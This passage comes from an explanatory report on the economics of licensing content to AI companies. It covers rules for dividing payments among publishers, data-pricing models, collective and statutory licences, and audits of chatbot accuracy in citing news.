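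One specialised information site rose from 95th place under equal sharing to fourth under the first-reporter rule. The researchers don't believe it was first with those facts and suspect its timestamps are wrong. If a real market kept the convention of treating articles without a time as published at midnight, a publisher could gain by leaving the time off its articles.

Even accurate publication times show only who published first, which is not always who did the work. Two newsrooms can investigate the same story independently and publish an hour apart, or one can copy the other within a minute, and the index records both cases the same way.

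The indispensability rule favours publishers with exclusive content. Those that were the only source of at least one cited block collected 66.3% of the money. Premium publishers together received 49.6%, about the same as under the first-reporter rule, but a third of all the money went to different publishers.

A publisher can easily lose an exclusive to copying. If a fourth publisher copied P2's comment in the example, P2's payment would fall from $2 to $1.17 under the indispensability rule and from $1.33 to $0.83 under equal sharing, but would stay at $1 under the first-reporter rule. A publisher could also try to make its statements look exclusive by wording them so oddly that the software fails to match them with anybody else's. Mobius and colleagues regard the indispensability rule as the least robust and don't recommend it.

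Payments also depend on how the system counts repeated articles. If the imaginary reader picks a random article instead of a random publisher, an outlet that files ten stories containing the same fact has ten chances to receive the credit. This change alone raised the premium publishers' share under equal sharing from 41.9% to 45.3%, and it would encourage publishers to repeat themselves.

All these figures are shares of a total that the paper does not set. A publisher might prefer 1% of a large fund to 5% of a small one, and the low payments in Google's pilot suggest that the size of the fund could matter more than the rule for dividing it. The paper also doesn't model how publishers would change their behaviour, so the experiment can't show whether any of the rules would lead to more reporting.

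### Coverage is not truth

The index records that a publisher made a claim, not whether the claim is correct. Mobius and colleagues state that none of their rules makes payment depend on whether a claim is true. They consider this less serious than it sounds, because research finds that fabricated stories are a tiny part of the news people read. A report that quotes a politician's false statement can also be an accurate record of what the politician said.

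That defence works better against invented news than against ordinary mistakes. Suppose two newsrooms receive the same tip, and a chatbot's operator will pay $1 for the claim if the chatbot uses it in an answer. The careless newsroom publishes immediately, while the careful one spends an hour checking and publishes only if the claim is true.

| Rule | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
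|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | $0.50 each | Careless newsroom gets $1 |
| First reporter | Careless newsroom gets $1 | Careless newsroom gets $1 |

The careful newsroom never earns anything under the first-reporter rule. Equal sharing pays it something for a true claim, but pays the careless newsroom twice as much for a false claim as for a true one, because nobody else repeats the false one. The indispensability rule gives the same results as equal sharing when there is only one claim. A chatbot could remove the careless newsroom's advantage by recognising and ignoring the false claim, but it would then be doing the checking itself.

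The researchers say that paying for verified truth would need a signal from outside the index. That signal would not be easy to design. A buyer could refuse to pay for any block that its publisher later corrects, but publishers would then lose money by admitting mistakes. Counting the publishers behind a claim wouldn't reliably test its accuracy, because the index can't distinguish 20 newsrooms that confirmed a claim from one that made it and 19 that copied it.

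## Why might the market underpay for good data?

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how a market can fail when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. His example was used cars. Suppose half the cars for sale are worth $10,000 to a buyer and half $2,000, and the owners of the good ones won't accept less than $8,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $6,000. The owners of good cars therefore keep them, buyers realise that only bad cars are left, and the price falls to $2,000.

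He, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy*, argue that the reverse is true of training data. A developer can train small models on a sample of a dataset and measure how much it helps. The owner knows what the dataset contains but usually lacks the computers and expertise to measure its value for training. In their basic model, the developer knows the quality of every dataset exactly, while each owner has only a signal that is sometimes wrong. Good data still sells in this model, but its owner may get very little for it.

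### Uniform offers and selective buying

Suppose a dataset is worth either 100 or 20 to a developer and costs the owner 5 to prepare and deliver. The developer makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The owner will accept any offer that covers the cost, so the developer offers 5 whatever the quality. Because the offer is the same either way, the owner can't infer from it what the data is worth. The developer gains 95 from a good dataset and 15 from a poor one, and the owner gains nothing from either.

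Owners do better if they can name a price. Suppose the two kinds of dataset are equally common and each owner's signal is right 75% of the time. Ignoring delivery costs, an owner with a favourable signal expects the dataset to be worth

0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80,

and an owner with an unfavourable signal expects

0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20 = 40.

If owners ask for these amounts, the developer buys the good datasets, which are worth 100, at 80 or 40 and rejects the poor ones, which are worth 20. The developer gains most when the owner of a good dataset wrongly thinks it is probably poor and asks for 40.

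One dataset in eight is such a bargain, so a developer choosing among 20 owners has a 93% chance of finding at least one. If the developer needs only one dataset, it can benefit when owners are slightly better informed, because wrongly pessimistic owners become more confident in their mistake and ask for less. With 20 owners, raising the accuracy of their signals from 60% to 80% increases the developer's expected gain from about 48 to 58. Only near-perfect signals would eliminate the gain. He, Yang and Zhao recommend independent certification of data quality, but this result suggests that a mediocre certificate could help the buyer more than the owners.

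Testing costs the developer money too. In the example, testing a single dataset before deciding whether to buy it has an expected benefit of 15, so the developer would test only if the test cost less than 15.

The example simplifies the paper's equilibrium. An owner who knows the developer can test the data would ask for more, because they should expect a sale only when the data is worth the price. A pessimistic owner who asks 40 sells a quarter of the time and earns 10 on average, but would sell just as often at 100 and earn 25. An optimistic owner would also do better to ask 100, which would leave the developer with no bargains.

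The developer can still buy good data for less than it is worth when good and poor data are closer in value. If poor datasets were worth 60, a pessimistic owner would do best to ask 60 and be sure of a sale, so the developer could get a dataset worth 100 for 60. In the fuller version of He, Yang and Zhao's model, owners judge quality from their own costs and anticipate the developer's choice, but their prices still can't fully reflect quality because the owners don't know it.

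Selective buying harms quality much less than uniform offers do. When owners ask 80 or 40, a good dataset earns 70 on average and a poor one earns nothing. An owner who turns a poor dataset into a good one therefore gains about 70, close to the 80 the improvement is worth to the developer. With uniform offers, the owner gains nothing from the same improvement.

This reward applies only to the kind of quality that the developer tests. Small training runs measure loss or test scores, and Alber and colleagues' medical misinformation left ordinary test scores unchanged. A medical publisher may know far better than the developer whether anyone checked the doses it prints. Akerlof's original problem could still apply to accuracy, because a careful publisher may be unable to prove its care to a buyer. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* points out that owners also know their own costs better than buyers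 do. The buyer and seller in a single sale can therefore each lack information that the other has.

### A premium near the frontier

He, Yang and Zhao predict that good data will earn a premium only from developers who want very capable models. They measure capability, z, as the share of tasks a model can solve, and give the computing needed to reach it as

C = (1 − z)^(−1/b) − 1,

where b is the quality of the training data. Suppose ordinary data is free and has a quality of 1, and better data has a quality of 2. The most a developer would pay for the better data is the computing it saves.

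| Share of tasks solved | Computing with ordinary data | Computing with better data | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| 99% | 99.0 | 9.0 | 90.0 |

The saving grows without limit as the model approaches 100%. According to He, Yang and Zhao, this explains why cheap web text and expensive expert-made data can coexist in the same market.

The prediction depends heavily on putting quality in the exponent. In scaling laws that count quality as extra tokens, a better token replaces the same number of ordinary ones at any level of capability, so its maximum price relative to ordinary text doesn't rise near the frontier. Mohri and colleagues' experiments even suggest that strict filtering becomes less useful with enough computing. In the model, each developer also trains on a single source, whereas real developers mix many and may want only a little of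 the best one.

### Low pay and the loss of good sellers

He, Yang and Zhao warn that low pay could reduce the future supply of data, but they don't prove this, because the datasets in their model already exist. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) study that risk for annotators, the people who write and label training examples, in *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models*. Unlike He, Yang and Zhao, they assume that buyers and sellers see the same estimates of the data's value.

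Their central assumption is that underpaid sellers tend to leave and don't come back. In the simulations, the chance that a seller stays after each sale is

price paid / seller's ideal price.

A seller who gets half the ideal price has a 50% chance of staying after one sale and a 3% chance of staying after five. A flat price drives out the sellers with the best data fastest. At a price of 10, a seller whose ideal price is 20 has a 50% chance of staying after one sale, while a seller with better data whose ideal price is 100 has a 10% chance.

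A buyer that expects to keep buying can lose by paying too little. Suppose each new dataset is worth 2 to the buyer, the seller's ideal price is 1, and the buyer values a gain in the next round at 95% of the same gain today. If the buyer pays 1, it gains 1 every round, worth 20 in total. If it pays 0.5, it gains 1.5 at first, but the seller soon leaves and the expected total is only about 2.9.

This conclusion holds only if the fair price leaves the buyer a profit. Zhang and colleagues set the ideal price at the data's value to the buyer or the buyer's budget, whichever is lower, and in the example the budget is 1. If the buyer could afford 2, the ideal price would be 2 and paying it would leave no gain, so the buyer would do better to underpay, even if the seller left. The argument is therefore weakest for the companies with the most money.

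Zhang and colleagues then simulated 100 rounds of trading between ten sellers and two buyers, one with a larger budget than the other. The sellers offered sets of 300 questions and answers on mathematics, medicine or physical reasoning, and the buyers used open models with about a billion parameters or fewer. The team compared the fair price with half that price, a random lower price, and a flat price set at 10% of the data's average value.

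The low flat price helped buyers at first, but sellers left and even the richer buyer ran short of new data. Over time, the fair price earned sellers the most and was also best for the richer buyer. The poorer buyer lost at first because it couldn't afford much of the extra data, and gained only later.

The simulations show what would happen if underpaid sellers left at a rate the team chose. They are not evidence that real annotators behave this way. A company that can easily hire equally good replacements would lose much less. Fair prices would also be hard to calculate. On two sets of questions, the rankings from one fast valuation method had correlations of only 0.54 and 0.42 with rankings based on training a model on each example.

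### The originality penalty

Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, examine how a dominant buyer affects the effort that creators put into their work. They represent a creator's content as

s = X + ε + βη.

X is the best answer to a user's question, and ε is the creator's own error, which shrinks with effort. The term η is a trend or bias that many creators share, and β measures how closely this creator follows it. β is near zero for an original creator and high for an imitator. The developer combines everyone's content to estimate X and earns more revenue when the estimate is more precise.

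An effort of h costs the creator ch²/2, where c is a constant. To get that effort, the developer must pay ch for each unit, or ch² in total, which is twice the creator's cost. The developer therefore buys as if effort cost twice as much as it does. For a fully original creator, each unit of effort adds the same amount to precision, so the developer buys half the effort that would be best for society.

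Imitators lose less because their work overlaps, so the value of extra effort rises quickly when the developer buys less. In a very large group of identical imitators, this value is proportional to 1/h². Doubling the apparent cost then reduces effort by a factor of the cube root of 2, to 79% of the best level.

Dai and colleagues call this difference the originality penalty. The term means that original creators' effort falls further short of what would be best for society than imitators' effort does, not that original creators get a lower price per unit of effort.

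The result assumes that a single buyer sets every price and can verify creators' effort. It also treats shared ideas only as a source of error. That assumption is reasonable for a widespread prejudice or an outdated recommendation, but medical guidelines may agree because the evidence is good, and in that case departing from them would not make a source more accurate.

#### When creators rely on AI

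Dai and colleagues extend the model to creators who use AI themselves. As AI improves, imitators rely on it more and their work becomes more alike. New work from imitators then adds less to the next model, so the developer offers less for it. Since the developer pays everyone the same price, original creators get less too. With nine imitators for every original creator, the limit on the price would fall towards a tenth of the most that a unit of original work can add.

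If original creators left because of this, more text from imitators could not replace them. However much of it the developer bought, the model's precision, K, could not exceed the value that satisfies

K = 1 / [(σ² + λK)β²],

where σ² is the ordinary variation in the shared trend and λ measures how much better AI increases the shared bias. With σ² and β both equal to 1, the limit is 1 if AI has no effect on the bias and about 0.62 if λ is 1. Dai and colleagues describe this as a "curse of precision", because the model's own success makes its future training data worse.

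Original creators leave only if the developer pays a single price. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a developer able to recognise original work could keep paying more for it, so those creators would have no reason to leave. They think a single price is realistic because originality is hard to verify when a developer buys text in bulk. They propose joint bargaining as a remedy.

### Displacement under creator payments

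*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells creators' images alongside AI images, as Shutterstock does. The model has two creators, one better than the other, and customers with different tastes. The AI learns from both creators and can match each customer's taste exactly. Creators receive a share of the revenue from their own images, and a creator who leaves also withdraws their training data.

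If the platform doesn't pay for training data, it has to keep the price of creators' images low to protect the weaker creator's sales and so keep that creator's data. If it pays creators a share of the AI revenue, the weaker creator will stay even without sales, so the platform can raise the price of creators' images and move customers to AI.

In one of Luo and colleagues' illustrations, the creators' quality is 0.7 and 0.4 and their revenue share is 30%. The formulas give the results below. Income and profit are in arbitrary units, and creators' income is before costs.

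| | No payment for data | Equal payments | Payments weighted by quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker creator's share of sales | 4.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Better creator's share of sales | 34.9% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| AI images' share of sales | 60.2% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Weaker creator's income | 5.2 | 76.3 | 55.5 |
| Better creator's income | 36.7 | 90.4 | 111.2 |
| Platform's profit | 428.9 | 388.9 | 388.9 |

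Both creators earn much more when the platform pays for data, although customers buy far fewer of their images. Customers are worse off because creators' images become more expensive, but the total benefit rises. The platform would still not pay in this case, because paying cuts its profit by about 9%. In Luo and colleagues' model, a platform pays voluntarily only when creators' costs are so high that protecting their sales would cost it more than sharing the AI revenue.

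Weighting the payments by quality moves money from the weaker creator to the better one and changes nothing else. The platform keeps 70% of the AI revenue however the creators divide the rest, so its best prices stay the same. This holds when both creators' work improves the AI equally relative to its quality. If the weaker creator's data were much less effective, a weighted payment might not cover that creator's costs.

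Luo and colleagues fix the quality of each creator's work in advance, so their result does not show that paying for quality is pointless. Weighted payments might encourage creators to do better work, but we can't tell from this model whether they would.

### Could low prices be efficient?

All the theoretical results above come from models with a single buyer or platform, whereas several large AI companies now buy data. If two developers know that a dataset is worth 100 and the owner offers exclusive rights for 40, each has a reason to outbid the other until the price approaches 100. Competition helps owners less when they sell non-exclusive licences, as most publishers do, because both developers can buy a licence for 40.

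Even so, an owner can infer from a sale that its dataset is good, because a developer that tests data would never pay 40 for a dataset worth 20. The owner can then ask for more from the next buyer, or from the same one at renewal. Developers' advantage should therefore shrink with repeated dealing, especially over publishers that sell new articles every year. A developer that needs a steady supply also has reason not to drive away sellers it can't replace, provided it can still profit at a fair price.

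Owners could also test their own data. Training a test model like Niklaus and colleagues' would cost about $210 at the chip speed and rental price used earlier to estimate the cost of training on a book. A publisher could train one model with its archive and one without for a few hundred dollars, plus an expert's time. The results would be only a rough guide to the archive's value for a much larger model, and a small archive might have no measurable effect. Large publishers therefore probably know more about their data than He, Yang and Zhao assume, though individual writers may not.

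A low price can also be correct, because free web text is a substitute for most prose in general training. A high price for an existing archive could exclude small developers without producing any more text.

Low prices are inefficient when they prevent new work that would be worth more than it costs. Suppose checking an archive costs 30 and raises its value to a developer from 20 to 100. The check adds 80 in value, but an owner who expects an offer of 5 with or without it won't pay for it. If the check raised the archive's value by only 10, the same low offer would prevent a waste of money.

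### Evidence from real transactions

None of the four papers tests its predictions on real sales of data. The papers by He, Yang and Zhao, by Dai and colleagues, and by Luo and colleagues present mathematical models. Luo and colleagues based their payment rule on Shutterstock's fund for contributors but did not analyse the fund's payments. Zhang and colleagues used real models and questions, but simulated the sellers and their decisions to leave.

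Some of the background claims have better support. Dai and colleagues cite research showing that traffic to the programming forum Stack Overflow fell significantly after ChatGPT appeared, and a field experiment in which Google's AI summaries diverted readers from publishers. These studies support the concern that AI reduces creators' other income, but they don't show that buyers underpay for good data. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 report in *Time* that OpenAI used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour. The report is evidence of low pay, but it doesn't show that the best workers left because of it. To test whether developers buy selectively, researchers would also need to know which datasets the developers examined and turned down.

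## Would collective or statutory licensing value quality better?

Dai and colleagues propose that creators bargain jointly to get better prices. In a collective licence, an AI company pays one fee for many owners' content, and an organisation divides the money by agreed rules. In a statutory licence, the law lets the company use the content without asking but requires it to pay, often at a rate set by a regulator. Either system could pay publishers that now get nothing. But a careful publisher would earn more than a careless one only if the rules for dividing the money rewarded accuracy.

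### Who gets paid now?

*Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths* (2026), a report by Courtney Radsch and Karina Montoya of the Open Markets Institute, describes a market with three tiers. In the first, large AI companies make private deals with large publishers. In the second, intermediaries run marketplaces where smaller publishers can sell. Most publishers and creators are in the third tier and receive nothing. The report draws on more than 35 interviews and consultations, according to the institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*.

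*Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (Price, 2026) reports that OpenAI has agreements with about 35 publishers and Perplexity with about 20, while Microsoft invited eight to the launch of its marketplace. Local newspapers, regional broadcasters and publishers in languages other than English are mostly absent. A local paper may be the only source on its school board, so this market leaves out some of the information that is hardest to replace.

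Even publishers with deals are losing visitors. In 2025 the share of AI users who clicked through to their sites fell from 8.8% to 1.3%, while the share for publishers without deals fell from 0.8% to 0.27%. Radsch writes in Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) that the advantage of having a deal had "essentially evaporated". That is too strong, since publishers with deals still had a click-through rate almost five times that of publishers without them.

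Any percentage fee that an intermediary takes reduces a publisher's reward for better work. If a correction costs a publisher $60 and raises what an AI company will pay by $80, the publisher gains $20 without a fee but loses $4 with a 30% fee. Intermediaries' fees vary widely. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026), Radsch says that the marketplace TollBit charges publishers nothing, while ProRata keeps 50%. The two are not directly comparable, because ProRata also runs the search product that earns the money.

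Radsch's larger worry is that the companies whose AI products reduce publishers' traffic now also run the marketplaces that are supposed to replace the lost income. Microsoft, for example, buys content for its own AI systems in a marketplace it controls. Such a buyer could measure quality better than an independent intermediary, because it sees the answers and users' complaints about them. But it also gains from setting quality scores low, as does any platform that pays by its own scores.

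### The Internet Licensing Collective

The Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), formerly the RSL Collective, is a publisher-led nonprofit. It launched under its new name on November 12, 2026, with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms, and with Yahoo's AI search engine, Scout, as its first customer (announcement quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage*).

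Yahoo pays a blanket fee for access to the whole collection. ILC co-founder Doug Leeds told Guaglione that the fee depends on "demand-side revenue" and that the percentage rises as revenue grows, but declined to give the amount. Veseling (2026) reports in *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news* that the collective keeps part of what it collects to cover its costs, as the American music collective ASCAP does.

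Each publisher's share depends partly on how Yahoo uses the content and whether it credits the publisher. In Guaglione's example, an AI product uses one publisher's content to check a fact and displays another's detailed election results with a credit. The first publisher might receive less.

Neither factor measures accuracy, and the example shows how they could work against it. Suppose F is the money available, u is the number of times Scout uses a publisher's content, and w is the weight for that kind of use. A simple rule of this type would pay each publisher

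F × wu / (the total of wu for all publishers).

Suppose checking a fact has a weight of 1 and a credited display has a weight of 4. If a medical site corrects the dose in 100 answers and an entertainment site appears with a credit in another 100, the medical site gets 20% of the money and the entertainment site gets 80%. The corrections may have mattered far more to the people asking.

ILC may have other rules that reward accuracy. If not, it could add an accuracy score to the formula, and it is better placed to do so than a single buyer because every licensee could share the cost. Checking 400 random claims from each publisher would be enough to tell a 2% error rate from an 8% one. At $10 a claim, this would cost $4,000 per publisher, or $12 million for 3,000 publishers. Ten licensees could split that bill, or the collective could check only the publishers that AI companies use most.

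A collective's members might resist being paid according to accuracy. News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025) explains that collectives' codes of conduct often require them to treat members without discrimination, and that collectives often divide royalties by actual use. An accuracy score that applied the same test to everyone could satisfy such a code, but publishers with low scores would still have a reason to oppose it.

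Membership is also non-exclusive, so publishers can make separate deals and leave at any time. This helps a careful publisher that can get a better price alone. But an AI company that already has direct agreements with the best sources will pay less for the collection, which could leave the smaller members with little to divide.

It's too early to tell whether large AI companies will pay. Yahoo is an unusually friendly first customer, since Veseling listed it in April among the publishers the collective represented.

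### What music licences measure

Collective licensing has a long history in music. A radio station or website buys a blanket licence to play everything in a collective's catalogue, and the collective pays the owners. In 2008 a federal court set the fee that some internet companies, including Yahoo, would owe ASCAP. According to Loeb & Loeb's *United States v. American Society of Composers* (2008), the formula was

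fee = 2.5% × adjusted revenue × music's share of use.

A service with $100 million in adjusted revenue and a 20% share for music would owe $500,000. An appeals court later threw out the fees and sent the case back, but the formula is an example of how a blanket fee can vary with the amount of music a business uses.

The rule for dividing the money among owners is even simpler. IFPI's *Standard Distribution Principles* (2021), from the recording industry's trade body, divides radio revenue according to how long stations play each recording. A three-minute play therefore earns the same amount however good the song is.

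Basing royalties on the number of uses works reasonably well for music because listeners can hear whether they like a song, and stations have reason to play songs that listeners like. But a patient who gets a dose from an AI system usually can't tell whether it is right. Counting uses would therefore reward accuracy only if the system already used accurate sources more often.

Leeds accepts that music is an imperfect model, saying "a song is a song is a song, and content is very different". But collectives for text also base payments on things that are easy to count. The Swiss collective ProLitteris pays for online texts according to their length and how often people access them. From 2027 it will give more weight to length and less to access.

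### Statutory licences and levies

A statutory licence could reach the publishers that private deals leave out. According to a study for the European Parliament, summarised by Brookings, voluntary licensing leads to selective deals and biased, incomplete datasets. The study recommends statutory licensing with royalties set by a regulator, who would have to balance the interests of owners, AI companies and users while keeping enough incentive for new work.

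To find the best rate, the regulator would compare the extra work that a higher fee encourages with the AI use that it discourages. Here is an invented example, in arbitrary units:

| Royalty, as a share of AI revenue | Benefit from new work | Loss from reduced AI use | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 10% | 60 | 25 | 35 |
| 15% | 70 | 45 | 25 |

The best rate is 10%, although owners would prefer 15%. The benefit comes only from work that would not otherwise exist, so paying for old archives helps only if owners expect similar payments for future work. If the regulator divides the money by volume, publishers will have a stronger reason to write more articles than to check the ones they have.

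A single rate could even make things worse for the best sources. Under a compulsory licence, a publisher with the only reliable dosing information for a rare disease would earn the same rate as everyone else and couldn't hold out for more. Radsch favours a system that lets publishers opt out and make their own deals. That would preserve the careful publisher's bargaining power, though it would also let large publishers with ordinary content and strong lawyers leave.

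Another option is a levy on what AI systems produce instead of on their training data. Legal scholar Martin Senftleben thinks that licensing training data is unlikely to be sustainable at scale, and the blog post describes a possible alternative, a levy that collecting societies would distribute. The levy would take years to introduce, but how much AI companies owe would not depend on whose text a model used. The proceeds could also pay directly for checking medical references or covering subjects that lack a reliable source.

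The money from a licence might still not reach the people doing that work. Licence fees go to the rights holder, who is not necessarily the author, as Rijo (2026) points out in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*.

### Can publishers bargain together?

Publishers compete, so agreeing on a joint price could breach antitrust law. The Open Markets Institute wants lawmakers to let publishers negotiate as a group, and Radsch mentions earlier attempts in the US Congress, California and Oregon. The institute says group bargaining has worked in Australia and Canada, although those countries' bargaining codes covered publishers' dealings with online platforms in general.

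Denmark shows how difficult collective bargaining with AI companies can be. Almost the entire Danish news industry, including the public broadcaster, bargains through one organisation, DPCMO. The Reuters Institute reports that DPCMO has interim agreements with several search engines and a deal with ProRata, but none with OpenAI. DPCMO's chief executive says OpenAI doesn't dispute having trained on Danish articles but won't pay for them. In February 2026 DPCMO announced a lawsuit against OpenAI.

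A joint refusal puts pressure on a buyer only if the buyer can't get the content some other way. OpenAI had already trained on the articles, and many bots ignore publishers' instructions to stay out. The Open Markets Institute says the rate at which AI bots do this rose from 3.3% to 12.9% in six months. Publishers therefore need effective blocking or a legal victory before they can bargain over price, let alone ask for a premium for accuracy.

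Some publishers are working together without setting a joint price. SPUR, a coalition that the BBC, the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian* helped found, is developing technical standards and a licensing framework, but its members can still make their own deals. It gained more than 40 members in October 2026, including the *New York Times* and *The Economist* (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). Such standards could include a common way to report corrections, which would help buyers replace wrong or outdated text even if nobody paid extra for the corrections.

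### Sag's objection

In *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (2025), copyright scholar Matthew Sag argues that licensing can't supply the text that leading models need. He calculates that the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3. One work adds almost nothing to such a collection, so negotiating is worthwhile only with owners of many works, and there are too few of them. Sag also rejects a collective modelled on ASCAP, which licenses music. Nobody can reliably trace which works influenced a model's output, so the payments couldn't be based on use and would work more like a tax.

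#### Training

The volume argument is strong for training, even against a large collective. If 3,000 publishers each wrote as much as the *New York Times*, they would need 105 years to produce 15 trillion tokens, and most of ILC's members are presumably much smaller. They do have archives, and the collective also includes Reddit and Wikipedia. But Sag points out that Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts, so its membership doesn't give a buyer those users' permission.

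This shows that a developer could not license everything, but it could license the sources it most needs and use free text for the rest, if the courts allow that. At least one voluntary collective licence for AI training already exists, according to a statement to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property.

A statutory licence avoids the volume problem because it covers owners who never signed anything. But the payments would be too small to persuade a publisher to hire a fact-checker. If a developer paid $100 million for 15 trillion tokens, at the same rate for every token, a book of 130,000 tokens would earn 87 cents and a year of the *New York Times* about $316.

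Sag is also right about tracing, because current attribution scores are too noisy to set individual payments. For training, a collective could at best pay by broad category or fund particular kinds of work.

#### Retrieval

The objection is much weaker for retrieval, and Sag accepts that there is a plausible case for licensing when a system quotes or closely paraphrases what it retrieves. A search engine such as Scout needs only a few pages for each answer and can log them, so a collective can divide the fee by use, as ILC intends to do.

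The AI company still keeps the records, so the collective needs a right to audit them. The collective also has to choose a rule for facts that many publishers carry, such as one of the rules Mobius and colleagues tested. Because use is recorded, the collective could sample Scout's answers, compare the cited pages with current guidelines, and pay less for pages that were wrong. Doing the same for an archive in a model's training data would be nearly impossible.

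### The cost to new AI companies

New companies struggle to match large private deals. In *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access*, Peukert (2025) argues that developers now have to compete for data before they can compete on models, which favours firms that already have the most money and users. In ProMarket's *AI Content Licensing*, Kristelia García similarly argues that compulsory licences could lower the barrier for start-ups without harming content producers.

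Whether they would depends on the form of the fee. The rates below are only illustrations, since ILC hasn't disclosed its own.

| Annual fee | Start-up with $10 million in revenue | Company with $10 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | $50 million | $50 million |
| 10% of revenue | $1 million | $1 billion |
| 2% for the start-up, 15% for the large company | $200,000 | $1.5 billion |

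The fixed price is about what OpenAI pays News Corp in an average year, and the start-up could not afford it. A share of revenue is more manageable but can still hurt the start-up, because a company owes it even when it makes no profit. If the start-up's other costs were $9.5 million, a 10% fee would turn a $500,000 profit into a $500,000 loss. Leeds says that ILC's rising percentage is meant to leave room for new companies, and Radsch suggests stricter rules for the largest firms, similar to the European Union's for very large online platforms.

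Free access would be cheaper still, but publishers are already restricting it. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) cites research showing that the more valuable content is, the more likely its owners are to withhold it. A start-up that can't afford a licence may therefore have to build its product on worse sources than its larger competitors use. A low collective fee could improve the quality of its sources, even if the collective paid every publisher at the same rate.

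A fee based on revenue also requires a rule for which revenue counts. A start-up that sells only AI answers would owe a percentage of all its revenue. A large company could give similar answers away inside its search engine and attribute most of the income to ordinary advertising, so the publishers would receive very little.

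## Do licensing deals make AI answers more reliable?

A chatbot with a licence and a direct feed of a publisher's articles still has to find the right article, read it correctly and credit it. Several audits have measured how often chatbots do this with news, but very few compare licensed publishers with unlicensed ones.

### Audits of AI answers about news

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University compared eight AI search tools using excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers. It asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search found the original of every excerpt within its first three results. The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published that March, reports that the AI tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok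 3 got 94% wrong.

Licensing deals did not guarantee correct citations. *Time* had agreements with both OpenAI and Perplexity, and the tools identified its articles more accurately than those of most publishers. The *San Francisco Chronicle* also had an agreement with OpenAI, through its owner Hearst, but ChatGPT identified only one of its ten excerpts and gave no web address for that one. Perplexity Pro cited copies on other websites for three of ten articles by the *Texas Tribune*, a Perplexity partner. Ten articles per publisher are too few to measure the average effect of a deal. The test measured whether the tools could identify an article, not whether they got its facts right.

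The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a larger audit with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked each to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists graded 2,709 answers. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports significant problems in 45% of them. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, while the other assistants had them in 30% to 37%.

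The 45% includes sourcing problems as well as factual errors. Sourcing problems, such as a missing link or a link to a page that didn't support the claim, affected 31% of answers, and significant inaccuracies affected 20%. The graders worked for the broadcasters whose reporting the assistants were using, so they knew the stories well but had an interest in the result. The audit had no comparison group of licensed publishers, so it can't show whether licences help. A reputable source can still end up in a bad answer. Gemini answered a serious question about Elon Musk by presenting jokes from a satirical Radio France programme as fact.

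Newer systems do much better. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). The four best were right more than 90% of the time. When the team removed the answer options in a test on one later day, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average.

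The BBC tries to block AI companies' crawlers. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC and GPT-5 cited it in only 0.2% of answers, yet they answered 90.4% and 85.0% of the questions correctly, mostly by using other outlets that had the same facts. A licence with any one newspaper may therefore add very little accuracy when a story is widely reported.

The chatbots did worse when the right source was harder to replace. Accuracy on Hindi questions was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five services. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, the chatbots found English-language pages that gave 10% to 12%, but the BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%. Across all languages, 71.5% of errors happened because the chatbot found no relevant page or found one with different details. A licence is more likely to help if it gives chatbots access to facts that appear nowhere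 else.

### Do chatbots cite licensed publishers more?

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI tools in late 2025. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used the *Guardian*, which has a deal with OpenAI, in 58% of answers and never used the BBC. But the *Guardian* was also the most common source for Google's Gemini, which OpenAI's deal doesn't cover, and appeared in 53% of its answers.

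The largest comparison comes from two marketing technology companies, OtterlyAI and PressRanger, which looked at news pages that AI tools cited in June 2026. ChatGPT cited pages from OpenAI's partners 10.2 times each on average, compared with 6.9 times for pages from unlicensed publishers. But Google's AI Overviews cited publishers that have deals with Google slightly less often than comparable unlicensed ones, according to the companies' press release.

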